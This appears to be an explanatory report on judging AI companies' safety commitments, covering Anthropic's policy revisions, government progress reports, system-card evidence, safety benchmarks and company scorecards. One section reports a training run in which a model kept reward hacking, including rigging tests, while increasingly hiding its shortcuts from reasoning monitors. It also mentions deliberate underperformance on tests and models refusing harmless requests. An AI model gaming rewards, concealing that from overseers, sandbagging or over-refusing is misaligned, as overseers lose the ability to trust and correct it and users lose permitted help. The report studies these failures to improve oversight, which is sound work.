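| Pause training until the required security is in place | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | Narrowed |
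| Protect weights from theft by states once AI progress doubles in pace | A recommendation to the industry; Anthropic itself plans security research | Moved |
| Publish summaries of reports on capabilities and safeguards | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Widened |
| Notify the US government when a model needs more than basic protections | Nothing | Dropped |
| Prepare and rehearse procedures for pausing training | Nothing | Dropped |
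| Commission a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed procedure | The same | Kept |
| Publish a new version before it takes effect | Publish it before or on the day it takes effect | Narrowed |
| Nothing | Maintain a public roadmap of safety goals | Added |
| Nothing | Obtain a public outside review of some Risk Reports | Added |

The number of commitments in the selection falls only slightly:

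new total = old total − dropped − moved + added = 7 − 2 − 1 + 2 = 6

Someone who counts the commitments in the current text will find six and see no withdrawals. They might also count the Risk Reports as wholly new, since Anthropic introduced them as a "new requirement". The reports improve on the summaries they replaced because they are fuller and cover how a model's abilities and safeguards work together, but some of their contents were already required.

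Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only if the report both covers a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, and has had information removed that readers would need to judge its conclusions. Anthropic says its roadmap goals are "not hard commitments", but it promised to grade its progress on them in public, and it keeps an archive of old goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company completed a goal on finding ways around its own safeguards, ahead of a January 2027 target, and then took it off the roadmap. Someone who counted only current goals would miss both completed goals like this one and withdrawn goals.

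Critics usually say that Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. "Narrowed" is more accurate, but the change is large. The new duty to delay applies only to highly capable models, whereas the old one also covered models that could help people make biological weapons. For highly capable models, the two versions compare as follows:

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
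|---|---|---|
| None will soon have such a model | Pause until the required safeguards are ready | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained |
| All that have one, or soon will, have strong safeguards | Pause until the required safeguards are ready | Delay until its own are at least as good |
| The evidence is unclear | Pause until the required safeguards are ready | No duty to delay |
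| One is moving ahead without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards if it acknowledges the overall risk and presses for regulation | No duty to delay |

The third row matters most, because companies seldom know much about their competitors' unreleased models. Version 3.0 no longer binds Anthropic when it is unsure, as the old text did. It does add a check, shown in the fourth row. If comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the Risk Report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on policy changes.

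### Later changes in 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1, in April, redefined the threshold for AI that automates AI research. It also added that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the policy did not cover, but outsiders could not check whether the company had done so. Version 3.2 gave the Trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 raised the higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model previously met this threshold if it could significantly help a capable team, but now it must be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

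The July changes in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) strengthened one commitment and weakened another, so a single rating for the whole version would hide one of these changes. The company must now disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report. But it can now show the unredacted report to as few as 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance, so fewer people can object.

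*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models. Version 2.2 had a similar threshold, which Anthropic would reach if it observed or projected two years' worth of average progress in one year. Reaching it required at least enough security to stop state-backed thieves. Under version 3.4 Anthropic instead has to carry out ambitious security research, log and monitor its critical AI development work, and report on both. The definitions differ, so Anthropic might not have met the old threshold on the same day. But a reader with only the July text would not know that Anthropic had ever required a particular level of security after such a finding.

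### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic's official reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, which might raise the total risk. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME, as Gallagher reports, that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

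Holden Karnofsky was concerned instead that burdensome thresholds put pressure on Anthropic's staff to find that a model lacked dangerous capabilities. Anthropic also gave the technical reason that it could not specify in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, and that it had found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid.

The version record partly supports Karnofsky's account. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its newest model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Version 3.0 no longer has that threshold. A critic could reasonably say that Anthropic removed a rule just as it was about to apply. However, crossing the threshold would have required a certain standard of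 security and a written safety case, not necessarily a pause, and Anthropic had already started publishing reports on the same risk.

Critics reply that competition was foreseeable when Anthropic wrote the policy, and that a commitment to pause is useful only if it holds when pausing is expensive. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors would not tolerate the cost. Another objection is that Anthropic could have made the commitment conditional from the start if it meant it that way. The footnote about competitors did make it partly conditional. But the first page of the same document described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards and did not mention competitors, so most readers would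 have understood the commitment as unconditional.

The footnote also weakens Anthropic's official reason. Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and the footnote already let it respond if a competitor did move ahead recklessly. The collective action problem therefore justifies an exit in that situation, but not removing the duty that applied when the evidence was unclear. Karnofsky's argument is a better defence of the rewrite because it applies whatever competitors do, but it also supports having someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. The two sides disagree less about this than they seem to. Gallagher says the old policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic, and Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that third parties should ideally judge every frontier developer's safety case.

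Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that by the end of November 2026 Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that its chief executive also disclosed a delay in training. This counts against the prediction that a company without a binding rule would never slow down.

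But the pause is an action, not a commitment, and Anthropic can end it without breaking its policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that announced these steps, Amodei still calls pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable", and hopes to formalise the company's voluntary steps over time. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). If the formalised steps or the framework include a duty to pause, the record should link it to the old duty and show how much of that duty has been restored, or a partial restoration will look like a new commitment.

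### The separate framework for California

Shortly before California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with it. Gallagher objects that this framework is enforceable but has little in it, while nobody can enforce Anthropic's detailed policy.

Anthropic calls the RSP "our voluntary framework", which supports the first half of the charge. The second half depends on Gallagher's claim, which comes from a campaign group, that the compliance framework sorts risks into tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anyone can test this by asking, for each tier, what Anthropic must do when a model reaches it and what would count as failing to do so. If there is no answer for any tier, the charge is correct, and an auditor who found Anthropic in full compliance would have learned very little.

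Anthropic says it covers legal requirements in separate documents because their scope differs from the RSP's. It wants the RSP to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and it uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, while the California law defines such terms with specific thresholds. This is a good reason to have two documents, since a company shouldn't have to rewrite its main policy whenever a legislature defines a word differently. It doesn't explain why the legal document would leave out safeguards that the voluntary one contains, though the risk of a fine might explain it.

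The February rewrite has made the contrast less sharp, because the voluntary policy now contains fewer firm duties too. California's 30-day rule on justifying changes presumably does not cover a separate voluntary policy, but Anthropic published its reasons for version 3.0 anyway. A version record that followed only the compliance framework would have missed this rewrite, which was the most important change of the year.

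### Competitor clauses at other companies

Three other developers have made some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Meta's thresholds include a comparison with other developers through the words "uniquely enable".

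OpenAI's clause is the easiest to check, because lowering a safeguard without an announcement would be a breach. Google DeepMind did not specify which competitors, or how many, would have to act, so it could cite its clause at almost any time.

According to the summary in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or eliminated" earlier commitments to pause. That phrase covers quite different changes. OpenAI's 2025 framework still requires the company to halt development at its Critical threshold, and its competitor clause narrows that duty without eliminating it. A clause-by-clause record would show which commitments were weakened and which were eliminated, unlike a joint verdict on four companies.

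### When a revision is legitimate

A revision is not in itself evidence of bad faith, because tests go out of date, and even a looser rule can be an improvement. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it changed the interval to six months. It published the lapse and the change together with its reason, which was that frequent deadlines had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. That reason was plausible, even though the change could look like a company relaxing a rule because it had broken it.

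Outsiders can check whether a company gave notice of a change, explained it and provided for a transition. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect, so nobody outside had time to object. A company could easily give a month's notice before loosening a rule, and still tighten one immediately in an emergency. Anthropic did give reasons for the rewrite as a whole. It also offers marked-up comparisons for several smaller revisions, but not for 3.0, which the change log only describes as a comprehensive rewrite, with a link to an explanation. This is not enough to show readers each change. For example, Anthropic may have had a good reason to drop its duty to notify the US government, but a reader has to compare two long documents to discover that the duty is gone.

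When a company changes a commitment, it can keep the old rule for models already in training or testing and apply the new one only to models it starts later. The company then couldn't relax a rule for a model in response to that model's own test results. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons, but it set no transition period for the commitment to pause. If a company believes that waiting would be dangerous, it can publish its reasoning, name the affected models, and ask an outside reviewer to comment before the change takes effect.

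## Reading progress reports

To judge a progress report, a reader needs the wording that applied during the period it covers, which is another use for a version record. Suppose a company writes, "In 2026 we expanded our external red-teaming programme." A reader can work out how much that claim is worth by asking six questions:

1. What did the company promise? If it promised outside red-teaming of every new model before release, it could expand the programme and still break the promise.
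2. What exactly does it report? "Expanded" could refer to testers, hours, models or budget.
3. Is that an output or an outcome? An output is something the company produces, such as a policy or a test. An outcome is the change in risk or conduct that the company wanted the output to bring about. Hiring more testers is an output, while a model that has become harder to misuse is an outcome.
4. What is the baseline? Four tests in a year is twice as many as two, but it may be a smaller share of the company's releases.
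5. Who checked? A finding from a government institute with its own access deserves more confidence than one from the company's own staff.
6. What did the company leave out? It might have skipped its most capable model, or omitted a test that went badly.

Companies and governments report outputs far more often than outcomes. They sometimes do this to look good, but some of the events they most want to prevent, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to design, are too rare for anyone to measure a decline. The best available evidence is usually a measure between outputs and outcomes, such as how many of a fixed set of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards succeeded this year compared with last year.

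### The US AI Action Plan after one year

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, contains 103 recommendations. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), a review by a Washington research institute, sorts them by what the public record showed on 27 August 2026:

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
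| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |
| **Total** | **103** | **100%** |

An official who adds the top three rows and says that 68% of the recommendations have progressed and a critic who says that only 7% are complete could both be right. The Wilson Center led with the more favourable version, that a majority had seen progress.

The true completion rate is uncertain because 33 of the 103 recommendations are unverifiable. If agencies had completed all 33 without telling the public, 40 of the 103 would be complete, or 39%. If they had completed none of them, the rate would stay at 7%. Excluding the 33 and dividing by the remaining 70 gives 10%, which is misleading because it ignores the missing evidence.

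Even "complete" means less than it seems to. It covers recommendations for which the administration had finished "a public administrative output", and the Wilson Center found the record strongest where a department could comply by issuing a document. It found much less evidence of results:

| Area | Output | Outcome not yet visible in public |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | Evaluations of several Chinese models | Agencies using the findings when they buy software or protect infrastructure |
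| Government purchasing | Negotiated access to commercial AI systems | Better purchases across government |
| Data centres | Two projects in a fast-track permit scheme | Shorter waits for permits |
| Power grid | About $1.9 billion in funding on offer | New transmission capacity |

The Department of Energy identified 16 possible federal sites for data centres in April 2025, three months before the plan came out, so crediting the plan with all of the department's work on sites would overstate the plan's effect.

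The Wilson Center broadly approves of the plan and attributes the slow progress on infrastructure to the difficulty of building in America, not to the administration. Its finding that few results have appeared is therefore more convincing than it would be from an opponent.

None of these percentages measures progress on AI safety, because most of the plan is about energy, exports, worker training, government purchasing and other subjects. The count also gives a request for public comments the same weight as a rebuilt power grid. A reader interested in safety would have to count the safety recommendations separately.

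On biosecurity, for example, the plan called for stronger checks by companies that make DNA to order, so that nobody can buy the parts of a dangerous virus. The Wilson Center found no new government-wide rules with the enforcement the plan had requested. It also found no government-convened system for these companies to warn each other about suspicious customers, though it accepts some of the work may be secret.

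### A testing framework that nobody outside can read

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, which the White House declined to publish in August. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), finalising that framework was the last action the order required. Someone who judged the order by its outputs could therefore call it 100% complete, although the public can't find out what the companies agreed to do or whether they have done it.

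Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, and 27 other organisations asked the president in September to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. Their letter accepted that some portions might have to stay confidential, but asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. This distinction is sensible because publishing the exact test questions could help someone cheat or build a weapon, but it is hard to see how anyone could misuse the length of a review or the name of the office that conducts it.

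Outsiders can at least observe what the government and the companies do. The order disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and that same month OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes the administration on many issues, concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. Both events happened before the administration finished the framework, so they are evidence that the administration can influence a release, but not of the standard it now applies. They are also a reason to be careful with any future report that every company "voluntarily" took part.

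### What companies reported to the OECD

In September 2025 the OECD (2025) announced that the leading developers were taking "significant steps" towards more robust and secure systems. The evidence came from answers to its questionnaire on the G7's Hiroshima code. The underlying OECD analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, more cautiously describes its findings as "preliminary insights" from 20 submissions. The respondents included advisory firms and educational institutions as well as leading developers, and all of them were describing their own practices. The safest conclusion is that these organisations reported taking such steps.

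Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (*The HAIP Reporting Framework*, 2026) reviewed 24 submissions, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had worked with the scheme. They found that most organisations did not clearly separate the measures they had in place from those they were planning or piloting. Many described red-teaming programmes, but few gave figures such as error rates. This was partly due to the questionnaire, which often asked whether an organisation did something but not how, so a company with a weak privacy policy could truthfully give the same answer as one with a strong policy.

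The submissions ran from 9 to 60 pages, and a third relied heavily on links. Some companies used links to add detail, while others used them in place of answers. A company can edit a linked page later, which makes it hard to compare one year's answers with the next. Some of the large model developers, which had the staff to answer fully, were vague about their practices and pointed to their own safety frameworks and system cards. Those links may lead to a document that the company also cites for its White House, Seoul and EU commitments.

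Several participants said the exercise had clarified roles and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams, according to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*. That is at least a change in conduct, although again the companies reported it themselves. Participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports, arguing that it could penalise honesty and discourage others from taking part. A company that admits a weakness could indeed rank below one that leaves it out. But readers can compare reports without ranking them. Bogen and colleagues suggest that each company state which parts of its submission have been independently audited, by whom, when, and with what findings.

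The number of submissions can also be misread. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* puts the first round at 25 reports, but the 2025 analysis it refers readers to covered only 20. The OECD has since introduced a second version of the questionnaire to attract a wider range of organisations, and its next review will draw on submissions up to 1 September 2026. If that review covers 40 organisations, the increase alone will not show that practices have improved. Comparing the answers of organisations that reported both times would be more informative.

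### Whether the tests in a system card support its conclusion

System cards usually contain much more evidence than the Hiroshima reports, including test scores, but a reader still has to check whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion. The website AISafetyClaims.org, launched in a trial version in 2025, checked this for tests of dangerous capabilities. Its announcement, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, describes its examples as "cherry-picked bad stuff", so they illustrate a problem but don't show how common it is.

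OpenAI concluded that its o3 model could not yet meaningfully help novices create biological threats, though it was "on the cusp" of doing so. Yet o3 matched or beat the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests the website examined, and did well on the fourth. OpenAI could reasonably think that answering questions about laboratory work is easier than helping a novice do it. But it did not explain how it got from the scores to its conclusion, or which scores would have led it to a different one.

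Low scores can be just as hard to interpret, because they depend on elicitation, meaning how hard the testers try to get the best performance out of a model. Anthropic reported 24% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and 21% for the previous version. METR, an outside testing organisation, had earlier got 51% from the previous version. That 30-point gap between testers was ten times the gap between models, though Anthropic warned that differences in infrastructure meant its scores and METR's were not directly comparable. Meta had concluded from low scores on its own hacking tests that current language models were unlikely to disrupt cybersecurity. When other researchers let the models reason step by step and use tools, the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%.

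The number of attempts also matters. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Anthropic had once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten attempts, but for Claude 3.7 Sonnet it reported single-attempt results on a well-known coding test. The ten-attempt figure is closer to the real risk from an attacker who can keep trying.

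These models are now old, and some companies' reports have become more thorough. According to the website, Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro barely mentioned elicitation. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on elicitation, independent outside testing, and whether the model might deliberately underperform.

Weak support for safety claims extends beyond the largest developers. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule graded 412 claims from model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and from reports by HELM, a testing project. Only 38.1% of all the claims were well supported, and only 26.3% of the safety claims were. These figures may not apply to the long system cards of frontier developers.

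Omissions are harder to spot than weak arguments, because a reader has to know what could have been included. The easiest method is to compare a system card with earlier ones and look for tests that have disappeared. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and others from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable Anthropic's reporting was.

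### A measure that improved while the model's behaviour got worse

Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon includes an unusually clear case of a misleading metric. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read that reasoning for signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. A coding model might, for example, rig the test that checks its program. Google examined a small training run in which the penalty for shortcuts also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

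| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of reward hacking in its solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that it did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that the number rose by 26%, in line with the signs in its solutions. It would then take 126 shortcuts at the end:

unmentioned at the start = 100 × 11.2% ≈ 11

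unmentioned at the end = 126 × 36.4% ≈ 46

The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled. The number of mentioned shortcuts would have fallen from 89 to 80, or about 10%, far less than the 61% fall in the vocabulary. A company that tracked only the vocabulary could have reported a large improvement in a model that was taking more shortcuts.

Google itself reported the problem, along with a baseline and a comparison. In a similar run after Google hid the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. The run was not part of any production model, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon. When any company reports that a warning sign has become rarer, a reader should ask whether it trained the model to avoid the sign.

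### Safety scores that rise with general ability

A safety score can also rise simply because a model has become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to measure how much this happens with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. It defines safetywashing as presenting gains in general ability as progress on safety. The language models tested in the paper are now out of date, but the method still works.

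They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put all the scores on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. Each model's capabilities score is its total on that combination:

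capabilities score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

Here *z* is the model's rescaled result on a benchmark and *w* is that benchmark's weight. This one number captured about 71% of the variation between the chat models. The researchers then compared the models' order on the capabilities score with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, the formula is:

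*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. A result of 1 means that the orders are identical, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other. An invented example with five models shows how it works:

| Model | Capability rank | Rank on safety test X | Rank on safety test Y |
|---|---|---|---|
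| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| **Σ*d*²** | | **4** | **14** |
| ***ρ*** | | **0.8** | **0.3** |

Test X mostly reproduces the capability ranking, so a company could expect a better score on it from any stronger model. Test Y contains more information of its own. For comparison, the real benchmarks of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren, Basart and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. They scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, and the results varied widely:

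| Safety benchmark | What it rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
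| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study closely tracked general ability. A better score on one of these may still reflect a real improvement, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is a better model. But a company can't credit the improvement to its safety work if a larger model would have brought it anyway, which is the problem of additionality again. A low correlation with general ability doesn't make a benchmark good either, because a badly designed test might correlate with nothing. The negative correlations are concerning because more capable models tended to do worse on those tests. A company could therefore report better scores on truthfulness and ethics for a model that also knew more about biological weapons.

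Later research supports the concern about accuracy and honesty. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren, Agarwal and colleagues introduced the honesty test that xAI later used for its 50% limit. They found that many tests meant to measure honesty measured accuracy instead, and that larger models were more accurate on MASK but no more honest.

Other studies have shown that the correlation depends on which metric and which models the researchers choose. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, in which a model reads records of AI agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. Models' average accuracy on the two kinds of record had a correlation of 0.71 with their scores on a general knowledge test. For the share of safe records labelled correctly, the correlation was 0.85 across the first nine models but only 0.16 across 20, so a correlation from a handful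 of models is weak evidence.

The same study found a simpler flaw in R-Judge's headline score, F1, which gives no direct credit for recognising safe records. If a fraction *π* of the records are unsafe, a program that labels everything unsafe gets:

F1 = 2*π* ÷ (1 + *π*)

With 52.7% of the records unsafe, that comes to 0.69, higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models. A model can also appear safe because it is weak. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best safety score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. The score depends on how much of each task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses.

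A single overall safety score can also hide trade-offs. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across as many as 192 models and found that one underlying factor explained only 47% of the variation between models. Three factors explained 77%: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so scores on the two kinds of benchmark were negatively correlated, at roughly −0.7. A developer could therefore raise its score on harmful requests by making a model refuse more of everything, so a developer that claims refusals have improved also needs to report the refusal rate for harmless requests.

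## How scorecards turn commitments into grades

A benchmark score describes one model, but buyers and legislators often want to judge a whole company. A scorecard combines test results, published documents and promises into a single grade for the company. Its compilers have to decide what counts as evidence, what to do when evidence is missing, and how much weight to give each item. Two careful teams can make these choices differently and so rank the same companies in a different order.

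### Thirty questions about the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues released all 480 answers to their 30 yes-or-no questions about the 16 White House signatories, with a reason and a source for each, so their decisions are unusually easy to inspect. OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 4 of 30 (13%), but it signed a year after the first companies and had only five months to publish anything before the cut-off at the end of 2024.

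Protecting model weights had the lowest average score, at 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on all three questions because public evidence was lacking, though they may have security measures they haven't disclosed. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about what they had done.

Companies can still be criticised for this silence, because some disclosed security measures without helping thieves. Anthropic disclosed that it had a programme for insider risks, and OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments with access controls.

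Some questions didn't apply to every company. Fourteen of the 16 got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. That credit was worth four points, as many as Apple got in total. The researchers made no similar allowance for protecting model weights, although they note that some signatories largely don't develop models. Treating both cases as "not applicable" and leaving them out of the total would have been more consistent.

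Under the researchers' rule, a company could also earn a point for a constructive step even when its other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The rule kept the scoring consistent, but it means the point does not measure Meta's overall record with children.

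Two of the researchers answered all 480 questions separately and agreed on 363, or 76%. Two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time, so 76% is moderate agreement. The whole team then settled the other 117 by discussion. Ambiguous wording in the commitments was one of the main causes of disagreement, and no scoring method can fully fix that.

The average score that Wang and colleagues report for the 16 companies is 52% in the abstract on the publisher's web page, 53% in the abstract of the revised preprint, and 54% in the abstract printed in the final paper. The change from 52% to 53% came from rescoring, which raised the average in the results from 52.3% to 53.3%, equivalent to five more yes answers out of 480. For example, the share of companies credited with sharing information with one another rose from 44% to 56%. The 54% looks like a slip, because the results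 section of the same paper gives 53.3%, so 53% is the figure to cite.

The final paper also gives two averages for protecting weights, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. Only 17% is possible. Only five companies scored above zero, and none got more than two of the three points, so the average can't exceed 10 points out of 48, or 21%.

### The same answers averaged two ways

The White House commitment on public reporting accounts for seven of the 30 questions, while the one on rewarding outsiders who report flaws accounts for two. Suppose a company met all seven of the first and neither of the second. Over those two commitments, its score could be either of these:

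by question = (7 + 0) ÷ (7 + 2) = 78%

by commitment = (100% + 0%) ÷ 2 = 50%

Averaging scores by question or by commitment is legitimate. Averaging by question gives a commitment more weight just because the researchers found more to ask about it. Averaging by commitment weights all commitments equally, but then each question about rewards for outsiders counts 3.5 times as much as one about public reporting.

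The headline scores are averages by question, which is why OpenAI's 25 out of 30 appears as 83%. The revised preprint by Wang and colleagues also has a table that averages by commitment, and the order near the top changes:

| Company | Yes answers | By question | By commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% | 85% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% | 77% |
| Google | 23 | 77% | 72% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% | 74% |
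| Apple | 4 | 13% | 11% |
| Average of all 16 | | 53% | 48% |

Microsoft overtakes Google because a point counts for more in a commitment with fewer questions. Microsoft earned two points that Google missed, in commitments with two and three questions, while Google earned three that Microsoft missed, in commitments with three, four and seven. A difference of a few percentage points between companies ranked next to each other therefore means very little, but the gap between OpenAI and Apple is very large under either rule.

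The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, with an average of 74% against 41% for everyone else. Most of them earned a point for membership, because the Forum shares information about risks, but one point is worth only 3.3 percentage points. The six were also among the first seven companies to sign, and they include some of the largest companies in the group. The scores don't show how much of the gap comes from membership, early signing or having more staff to write things down.

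### Letter grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2026), now in its fourth edition, grades nine companies on much more than one set of commitments. Its 37 indicators fall into six domains, from risk assessment to plans for controlling AI far more capable than today's. Seven outside experts each graded the domains they knew, using evidence the Institute had gathered up to 3 June. They could weigh the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The Institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

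| Company | Score | Overall | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D− |

The scale runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, with a C+ at 2.3 and a B− at 2.7. The finding that no company did better than a C+ depends on rounding down. Rounding to the nearest grade would give Anthropic's 2.66 a B− and lift xAI and DeepSeek out of the F range. The Institute reports OpenAI's 2.28, just under a C+, as a C in the table and a C+ in the text. OpenAI got a C+ the previous winter, so whether its grade fell depends on which letter is used, and the numerical score is safer to quote.

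Comparisons between editions also need care. The Institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on major safety incidents and military use. Both are in the current harms domain, where xAI got an F. xAI also failed to return the Institute's survey for the first time. Its fall from fourth place to seventh may therefore partly reflect new questions and missing answers. But reviewers also had serious complaints about its conduct, including the use of its Grok model to make nude sexual images of real people.

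A panel can notice things that a checklist would miss. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well on paper, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which discourages people from criticising it. However, outsiders cannot reconstruct a grade, because there are no fixed weights and the Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. A C could mean that everyone gave a C or that the panel split between A and F.

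Reviewers also differed in how they treated missing evidence, so a company that discloses nothing can look better or worse depending on the reviewer. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers. Even when companies do disclose information, the Institute can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true.

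The Institute's own views also affect the scorecard's design. Two of the ten indicators on information sharing are whether a company answered the Institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement that the Institute organised. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. A company could run excellent tests and publish them all while disagreeing with a ban, so a reader interested in disclosure has reason to ignore that indicator.

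### Ratings of what safety frameworks contain

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risks, rates only the frameworks. In its 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company finds, measures and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

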